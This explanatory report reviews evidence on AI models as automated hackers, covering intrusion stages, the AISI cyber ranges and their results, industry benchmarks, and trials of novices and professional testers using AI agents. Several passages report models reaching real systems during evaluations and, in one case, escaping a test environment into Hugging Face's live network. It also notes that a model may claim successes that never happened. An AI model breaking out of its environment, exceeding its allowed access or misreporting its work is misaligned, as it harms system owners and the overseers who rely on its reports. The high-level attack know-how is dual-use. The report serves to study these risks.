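# How states and criminals use AI models as automated hackers

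## What does it mean for an AI model to do the hacking?

In everyday use, hacking means getting into other people's computers without permission, usually to steal something, cause damage or demand money. Hackers have had automatic tools for decades, but a person still had to read the results, decide what to try next and fix whatever went wrong. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of that work, and state-linked groups, criminals and lone attackers have all used them against real victims. Britain's computer-security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats this as a turning point in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December 2026.

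"Doing the hacking" can mean anything from correcting a line of code to running a break-in from start to finish. Knowing what a break-in involves helps to tell these apart.

### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers begin by choosing a target and learning what software it runs, who works there and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Then they get in, perhaps with a deceptive email, a guessed password or a flaw in an exposed program. The first machine they reach is rarely the one they want. It may be a receptionist's laptop with limited permissions, so they try to gain an administrator's powers and keep a hidden connection open. From there they move to other machines (specialists call this lateral movement) until they find the files they are looking for.

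What the attackers do next depends on who they are. A spy quietly copies documents and stays in the system. A criminal gang typically copies the data, destroys the backups, encrypts everything so the victim cannot read it, and asks for money. This is called a ransomware attack. CERT NZ's *Lifecycle of a Ransomware Incident* describes much the same sequence, based on cases the New Zealand agency has seen.

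Some of these stages used to take far more effort than others. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten of Google's attack specialists to consider thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Equifax data breach and the NotPetya outbreak. The specialists estimated how much effort a Google expert of middling skill would need to repeat each attack without AI. Preparing the malicious software and other tools took the largest share, 36% on average, followed by studying the target at 19%. Installing the software on the victim's machine took about 3%. These are guesses by one company's experts about exceptional attacks, and work that takes a lot of effort doesn't always take skill, since much reconnaissance is merely tedious. But the pattern fits the usual account, in which writing the tools was the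 part few people could do.

Estimating what each stage requires separately leaves out another scarce skill, coordinating the whole operation. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, only the most technically sophisticated attackers could traditionally work across every stage.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

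Suppose a company sells a front-door lock that opens when someone slides in a metal strip bent to the right shape. The weakness in the lock is a vulnerability. The strip is an exploit, which in computing means code that takes advantage of a flaw. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maker has no fix for it, perhaps because it doesn't know about the problem, and anyone with the strip can open every house that has the lock. Once the maker finds out and mails its customers a free replacement part, the flaw is called a patched flaw, or n-day. Some households install the part that evening and others take two years, while burglars can study the new part to work out what was wrong with the old one.

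Zero-days get most of the attention, with some reason, since finding one can take an expert months, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out. AI developers also watch closely for models that can find them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes zero-day discovery as a major warning threshold in nearly every company's safety policy.

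Many break-ins use flaws that are already public. Even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that the victim was slow to patch, according to the NCSC's 2026 annual report, which Martin (2026) covered for the news site The Record in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. In May 2025, the NCSC reported in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation was down to days, and it expected AI to shorten that time further. So a model that could do no more than turn published flaws into working exploits, quickly and cheaply, would already matter a good deal.

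### From advice to action

An attack agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can take the steps of a cyberattack itself. This removes most of the work involved in using a chatbot, which only gives advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about an error message must understand the reply, type in the command, notice if it fails and return with a better question.

In the basic setup, a program runs the AI model's commands, so no person has to. Rodriguez and colleagues used a version of this to test one of Google's models on hacking puzzles. A controlling program gave the model a goal and a description of its surroundings. The model replied with a command, and the program ran it on a practice system and sent back the output. They repeated this up to thirty times.

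RAND, an American research institute, gave volunteers the chatbots of 2025 and up to eight hours for a set of hacking exercises, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer. It solved each of them in under an hour with little guidance. The models were also newer, so the switch from giving advice to running commands does not explain the whole gap.

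Attackers who want more than a single agent build an attack framework, which is the software around one or more models that gives them tools, memory and instructions and links the stages of an attack. A model may be capable of each step and still lose track of a job that runs for days, so the framework records what the model finds and carries the results of one stage into the next. An attack can therefore become more capable even if the model doesn't improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability with a deliberately simple setup, and acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the same models can do inside a stronger one. Guru and colleagues found something similar among real attackers. The group behind the first reported AI-run espionage campaign used 30 catalogued techniques, the same number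 as dozens of medium-risk attackers, but differed from them in how it chained the techniques together.

AI involvement in hacking comes in degrees. In an assisted attack, a person does the hacking and the model helps, for example by writing code or polishing a deceptive email. In a semi-autonomous attack, the model runs whole stages while a person directs it, for instance by choosing the victim and stepping in when the model gets stuck. In an unattended attack, the model runs the operation with nobody directing it. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers worry about unattended attacks because a human operator's skill and working hours limit an ordinary attack, whereas a fully autonomous system could work around the clock on many targets at once.

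The attacker's choice of AI product does not determine how much of the hacking the model does. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Although 80% of them had misused Claude Code, an AI agent, 69% had the model help develop tools and other resources for an attack, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Many attackers seem to use an agent as an assistant. That may be changing. Morris reported in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that by the second quarter of 2026, Google's threat researchers were seeing attackers move from using AI for isolated tasks to using agents that continue with limited human input.

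This report covers deliberate misuse, in which someone wants an attack to happen, even if the model carries it out unattended. It does not cover cases where a developer's own model breaks into outside systems during a test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' safety policies also distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards that arise from a model's abilities.

### Who attacks, and what has held them back

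State intelligence and military services mostly want secrets, and sometimes the means to disrupt another country's power or water supply. North Korea's hackers also steal money for the government. In the year to May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and it believed that about 75% had links to states. Both figures come from *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary by the defence think tank RUSI of a lecture by the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne.

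Some of this work goes through private firms. CPO Magazine reported that the NCSC's 2025 review linked three companies based in China to possible activity in Britain by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation. Large states are usually limited by a shortage of skilled people rather than money. Even a big agency has a limited number of people who can break into a well-defended network, and an expert who spends months on one target is not available for another.

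Organised criminals want money. Each victim takes hours of work that may earn nothing, so a gang concentrates on victims who look likely to pay and leaves many weakly protected ones alone. It can also buy skills that it lacks. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service to less skilled customers.

Politically motivated individuals and groups, often called hacktivists, want attention or disruption. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza have drawn in pro-Russian hacktivists, and it can be hard to tell whether they act independently of the Russian state. Most have lacked both the money and the training to cause more than brief disruption.

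Novice hackers, derisively called "script kiddies", may be after a quick profit or just want to impress their friends. According to Sperisen and colleagues, these novices previously could not exploit even a known flaw unless a more skilled programmer had written the code for them. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, consider them the attackers with the most to gain from AI-written code.

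All of these people already have a motive. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups are after, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work at greater scale. AI therefore affects the limits on what attackers can do, and those limits differ from one kind of attacker to the next.

### Uplift

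Researchers call that effect uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. If an experienced gang uses a chatbot during a robbery that would have succeeded anyway, the uplift may be a few saved hours.

The cleanest way to measure uplift is an experiment. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 people the same hacking challenges and gave half of them AI tools. They also distinguished "onboarding" uplift, which gets a beginner started and willing to continue, from "execution" uplift, which helps throughout the task. Nobody can run such a trial on a foreign intelligence service, so researchers must largely infer how much AI helps the most capable attackers.

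Uplift takes three forms. AI can make more people able to attack, it can let each person attack more often, and it can bring harder attacks within reach. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a model of the risk that shows how these combine. Reduced to its simplest form, it is a multiplication:

*expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

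AI could increase the number of people able to attack and the number of attacks each person carries out. It could also enable harder attacks, which Murray and colleagues treat as a better chance of success ("efficacy uplift") and an ability to go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims ("target uplift").

Because these four factors multiply, moderate increases in each can greatly increase the total damage. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $1 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by half, the expected damage rises to about $5.1 million. The factors can also move in opposite directions, as when an influx of beginners lowers the average chance of success even as the total damage rises.

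Murray and colleagues applied the full version to nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI of 2025 raised the risk in seven. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, which fits poorly with the common assumption that novices gain most. The estimates are uncertain, because human experts, nine in all, supplied them for only one of the scenarios, and language models standing in for experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

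The three forms also overlap in practice. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, considers what happens when the hardest parts of an attack become cheap enough to use broadly instead of only on selected victims. A technique that a spy agency once saved for a few embassies might then be used against a dentist's office, which would combine harder attacks with more frequent ones.

Developers' safety policies focus mostly on novices. The Frontier Model Forum observes that these policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may gain less from AI at first but could do the most harm. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a small improvement for thousands of beginners against a large one for a single group capable of a major attack.

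## How well can AI models break into networks on their own in tests?

To find out what a model can do without human help, researchers give it a goal, a budget and a practice system it is allowed to attack. Since 2023 these practice systems have grown from small puzzles into whole simulated company networks, largely because models kept solving the earlier ones.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

The puzzles come from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag task, the organiser hides a short piece of text, the flag, where outsiders should not be able to reach it. Anyone who produces the flag must have found and exploited a weakness, so marking an attempt takes no judgement.

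AISI's tasks range in difficulty from beginner to expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks in 2024, and no model solved an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

AISI also converts scores into human working time, because a percentage like that means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. It timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and had experts estimate the time for the rest. It then worked out each model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can be, in expert time, before the model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the time horizon was 16 minutes.

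In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean about 34-fold growth in two years instead of eightfold.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The measure has largely stopped working, because a test can only put a minimum on a model's ability when the model gets everything right. Sperisen and colleagues also concluded from their work at RAND that these puzzles may soon stop being useful.

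The puzzles also leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. Each puzzle is designed to have a flaw that a competitor can find, but an intruder in a company network can't be sure there is one. They may have fifty leads, most of them worthless, and a password from one machine may only become useful two days later on another. AISI says that even the expert tasks test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain together dozens of steps across many machines.

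### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated network built to test whether a person or a model can break into it. AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network, and the attacker's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, forty times the limit on the puzzles.

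Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published further results in May.

| Model and test | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
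|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | no result given |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer attempts in about a quarter of such tests, and six or more in about another quarter. So the rise from three completions to six may be partly luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the change from no completions to several, because AISI had given a number of earlier models the same 100-million-token budget and none had finished.

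Cooling Tower simulates an organisation with industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed there in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the attempt didn't test its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version got through both the office and industrial parts.

Both ranges make the attacker's job easier. AISI built each one with a vulnerable route for the model to find, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

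The score also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a higher one.

### Zero Energy

The Decoder reported that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, so AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

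*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of the range's defences. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, administrators do their work from a dedicated machine, and protective software runs on the computers. AISI also planted no way in, so a model had to find its own. The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

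AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three OpenAI models tested, solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed attempts, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

Sol's failure helps show how hard Zero Energy is. Sol nearly finished an older range, The Last Ones, but came nowhere near solving Zero Energy reliably. AISI cannot quantify how much harder the new range is, and it says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

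GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The figures in most headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the test, so the comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need to pass it.

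AISI gave the models only the objective. They formed hypotheses about how the network's systems behaved, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. This matters because an attacker who works out a new technique can break into a network that is secure against every well-known one.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking, its highest level, if the model can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second ability, and AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

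AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the public release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results therefore show what the models can do without those safeguards, not what an ordinary customer would get. How much of this capability an attacker could use depends on how well the safeguards work.

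### How far the results carry over to real networks

The most important thing missing from Zero Energy is a security team. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was there to investigate and respond. In a real company, someone who noticed the intrusion could disconnect a machine or change passwords, and at the median pace they would have had more than 15 hours to notice it. AISI accepts that its results cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

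None of the three ranges has cleanly tested whether a model can get into a company from the outside, where real intrusions begin. In the two earlier ranges, models start with access by design. AISI meant the models to start outside Zero Energy's protected systems, but a configuration mistake gave them more internal access than intended. They had no login details, yet AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will test outside and inside starts separately.

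The simulated company also differs from most real ones. Its network is small, has no real users and runs entirely on its own premises, which AISI acknowledges is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services. It is unclear whether this made the models' task easier or harder, because there was less to search but there were also no employees to deceive and no forgotten old servers to exploit. AISI also turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest software updates, both of which clearly favoured the attacker.

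Twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out a low success rate, but a model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. The larger uncertainty is that all twelve attempts were on the same network, so they don't show that the model could break into a different one.

The tests may also understate what the models can do, and AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

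### Models that reached real systems

In a two-week exercise outside the ranges, AISI staff used several leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is evidence that models can help people find weaknesses in real systems, but because people ran the search, it is weaker evidence about whether models can exploit those weaknesses alone.

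More direct evidence came by accident in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four such cases. According to its September assessment, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody was misusing the models, but these cases show that models can break into systems that nobody set up as test targets.

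These break-ins don't show that the models can defeat strong defences. Martin notes that in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing login details that someone had left exposed. A moderately skilled person could have done the same. The break-ins also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the list leaves out every test in which a model could have reached an outside system but didn't.

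In July, a model escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence and consulting contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, says the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities along the way. OpenAI has said that Astra, which was still unreleased in August, was not involved. If Booz Allen's account is right, at least one model could find new flaws and use them against a real company months before AISI published its Zero Energy results.

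### Tests by private companies

Booz Allen also ran its own test on 18 models from the United States and China. It combined two scores into what it calls the Cyber Weapon Index.

To get the first score, Booz Allen asked each model to find vulnerabilities in finished software without seeing the original source code. The easier version used flaws that testers had planted in a small piece of code, and the harder one required the model to find new flaws in a large piece. For the second score, each model attacked a live network without human help, once with login details and once without. Booz Allen awarded points for how far the model got through seven stages, from studying the target to taking control. It took the evidence from the network's own records, which is a sensible precaution, since a model may report a success that never happened. The index is the average of the two:

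*Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research score + attack progress score) ÷ 2*

Claude Mythos came first with an index of 80, based on scores of 74 for vulnerability research and 86 for attack progress. Of the 18 models, 17 got into the network, eight got at least as far as moving between machines, and only one could carry out the whole attack. This is probably the index's most useful finding, since it suggests that nearly every leading model can manage the early parts of an intrusion, even if very few can complete one. The overall score is less informative because a model that is excellent at finding flaws but poor at moving through a network could score the same as one with the opposite strengths, although they would be useful to different attackers.

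Booz Allen sells cyber services, and its report urges the United States to speed up its use of AI agents for attack and defence. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* criticises one of the report's figures because it has not been independently verified and supports what the firm sells. The article also notes that the index left out OpenAI's Astra. Booz Allen has since tested newer models and revised the rankings. The firm warns against giving too much weight to any ranking of models alone, because a good attack framework can greatly increase what a model achieves.

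Irregular, the security company, did test GPT-6 Astra. Its FrontierCyber test asks models to find zero-days in real software and hardware, so it avoids some of the artificiality of a range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
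| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are at best a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Astra still improved on Sol at every level except the top one. On a separate Irregular test of longer attacks, in which a model must plan and recover from setbacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. These results point in the same direction as those from Zero Energy but are much less lopsided. The model that solved AISI's range in every completed attempt failed most of Irregular's hard challenges and all of its elite ones.

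### The NCSC's reading

In a December post, the NCSC called the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability", but cautioned that they do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today (covered in KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The agency still thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British organisations' networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's recommended security standards.

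The NCSC expects defenders could probably detect such attacks. KBY Technologies adds that detection only helps if they respond in time. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attempt could begin at six in the evening, after staff had gone home, and end before midnight.

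## Does AI let people without hacking skills carry out attacks?

AISI's tests measure what a model can do when specialists set it up and let it work on its own. A beginner has to install the software themselves, describe what they want, notice when the model makes a mistake and know when the job is done. Any of these steps might stop them, and the best way to find out how often that happens is to watch beginners try.

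### RAND's trial with people

The RAND trial of 157 people mentioned earlier tested this. Aguirre and colleagues ran it for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with both novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a security background. They gave half of the participants leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

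The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading from the first steps of an attack to its completion. On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and the share of technical participants was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

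AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain, which is the "onboarding" uplift described earlier. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar effect in a case study of a computer science student with no hacking experience. The student found that an AI agent made it easier to get started by providing an overview and some structure.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, their times would raise the AI group's average time, and the true speedup would be larger than these figures.

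Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. The same people might have done better with a model that never refused.

### Why an 18-point gain can be down to chance

An 18-point gain sounds substantial, and it would be if it were real. The difficulty is the number of people behind it.

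Suppose about half of the participants were novices, 40 with AI and 40 without. If 12 of those without AI finished the easiest chain (30%), compared with 19 of those with AI (47.5%), the gap would be 17.5 points. That is close to RAND's figure, but it is a difference of only seven people. A few quick learners who happened to be in the AI group could account for much of it.

Statisticians measure this kind of luck with the standard error, which is roughly how far the gap would typically stray from its true value if someone repeated the trial with new volunteers:

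*standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points*

The 95% range runs from −3.5 points to +38.5, about two standard errors either side of the result. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gain of 38 points, which would more than double the number of novices who finish.

A trial of this size would probably miss a useful effect, so its finding of no significant uplift doesn't show that AI gave novices no help. If AI really raised the completion rate from 30% to 47.5%, a trial with 40 people in each group would find a significant difference less than 40% of the time. RAND would need nearly 120 novices in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it.

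The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain gap from another. With four groups of 40, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. RAND's numbers are consistent with novices gaining far more than technical participants, or less.

The results are clearer for the harder chains, which RAND reports that nearly all of the 78 or so people with AI failed to finish. If all of them had failed, the true success rate would very likely be below 4%. Because not quite all did, it may be a little higher, but the chatbots of 2025 plainly did not turn ordinary volunteers into capable hackers in eight hours. Even a small success rate could matter outside a laboratory. If 50,000 people tried and 2% succeeded, there would be 1,000 new attackers.

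### The same challenges, given to agents

RAND published the trial in May 2026, and within a month its follow-up with Claude Code made its results look out of date. The agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models that anyone could buy at the time, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts, and they mostly stepped in to deal with programs that had frozen.

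RAND's follow-up can't show how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from letting the models run commands. A hacking competition at an American university helps separate the two. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave human participants a chat assistant that used three Claude models, and ran several autonomous agents on the same models.

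With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best agent scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95. Claude Code scored 4,600 points. Opus 4.1, which RAND's volunteers had used as a chatbot, solved 8 of the 17 challenges inside Claude Code and 10 inside the best agent. So letting a model act on its own can make a large difference even if the model stays the same. But an agent also needs a good model, since none solved more than 3 challenges with the much weaker Haiku 3.5.

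The chat logs suggest that people added so little because they mostly just passed commands and output between the model and the computer. Most participants had said beforehand that they would want to understand the AI's commands before running them. But they typically ran a command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions.

In RAND's follow-up, researchers ran the agent themselves, and they knew what a solved challenge looked like and could tell a frozen program from a slow one. It was not a second trial with people, which would have randomly assigned beginners to work with or without Claude Code. In at least one case, a model built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than they would be from a fresh start.

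These are reasons to doubt the exact figures more than the main result. Detecting a gain of 18 points takes a large group of volunteers, but luck is unlikely to explain a change from almost no successes on the harder chains to success on all of them. And if the agent needs so little from its user, a beginner has less to get wrong. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect this obstacle to shrink, partly because a chatbot can explain how to do it. Ready-made tools could remove it. In December, ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) described a tool that automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills.

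### Who gains most in competitions?

AI could narrow the gap between weak and expert hackers by helping weak hackers most, or widen it by multiplying existing skill, so that experts gain most. Hacking competitions attract both groups, so their results should help show which is happening.

Tang and colleagues studied 41 of the university competition's 95 participants, most of them undergraduates. Those who knew a lot about both hacking and AI got the highest scores. Among people with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% got medium or high scores. Among people with neither, 85% solved one challenge or none.

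This result suggests levelling, with AI experience making up for a lack of hacking knowledge, but the evidence is limited. The researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, and "high" meant more than five. People in the high group were hardly complete beginners, whatever they said about their own knowledge. The groups were also small, and people were not randomly assigned to them.

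In the logs, users with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of their attempts, compared with 62% for more experienced users, and ran into more errors. On harder challenges, people with little hacking knowledge often gave the assistant too little information at the start and then spent a long time pursuing a wrong idea. Some kept resubmitting the same challenge in the hope of a better answer, which worked 13% of the time. Novices who used the assistant as a tutor did better. One kept asking it to explain things, solved several challenges and finished second among participants with no experience.

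Hack The Box, which sells security training, reports much larger numbers in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, based on a 72-hour online competition it held in November 2025. The report compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that had no AI. The solve-rate column shows how many times more often the AI teams solved a challenge, and the last column compares how long each group typically took.

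| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times higher | 1.4 times faster |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times higher | no figure given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times higher | 2.9 times faster |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times higher | 4.1 times faster |

AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was greatest when weaker teams were included, while their advantage in speed was greatest among the best teams. Coverage often stressed the speed figures. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams because they got trapped in unproductive loops.

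Even the overall speed comparison depends on how it is calculated. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average across all the teams that solved challenges, while Hack The Box reports that they were 43% faster. Both may be right, because Hack The Box used medians, and a few very slow teams can raise an average without affecting the median.

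Neither column shows whether AI helps weaker hackers catch up or makes skilled ones more effective, because Hack The Box grouped teams by how well they did in the competition. An AI team in the top 5% might be brilliant hackers, or mediocre ones with an excellent agent. Settling the question would require knowing how good each team was before it had AI.

The solve-rate advantage also falls partly because stronger teams have less room to improve. With 36 challenges, a team that would solve 2 unaided can triple its total by solving 6, while a team that would solve 24 can improve by half at most. Teams also chose whether to enter with AI, so the AI group may have had fewer casual entrants. More than half of the human teams that attempted a challenge never solved one, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams.

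### What AI adds to experienced hackers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 testers into pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. The agent was Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical practice network and earned points for the number and seriousness of the weaknesses they demonstrated.

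Testers with the agent averaged 66 points, compared with 27 for those without, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The trial was smaller than RAND's, but the effect was so large and consistent that chance is unlikely to explain it. The agent also helped people get further into the network. Everyone broke into the outer part, which was open to the internet, but 13 of the 20 testers with the agent reached the internal systems, compared with 3 of the 20 without.

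Yu and colleagues also let the agent attack the network alone. It scored 76 points, more than the average tester working with it, but never reached the internal systems. A single run is thin evidence, but it suggests that the testers helped the attack go much further without adding many weaknesses to those the agent could find alone. The lone agent kept working on a program that led nowhere, while one tester moved the agent off the same program and got inside. When another tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. A third tester accepted a similar report and gave up.

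Knowing when to overrule the agent takes experience, so in that sense AI multiplies existing skill. But these professionals' scores were closer together with AI, and the middling testers seem to have gained more than the strongest. The median score rose from 13 points without AI to 56.5 with it, while the top score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. The study included no beginners, so it can't show whether the same pattern would hold for less skilled people.

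### Levelling or multiplying?

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the agent could do the job alone. If it could, the user's skill hardly matters. By April 2026, agents could solve RAND's challenges and many competition puzzles on their own. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), only the winners of a San Francisco contest came close to solving every challenge in 2025. A year later, 16 teams solved them all, and the top ten had fully automated the work.

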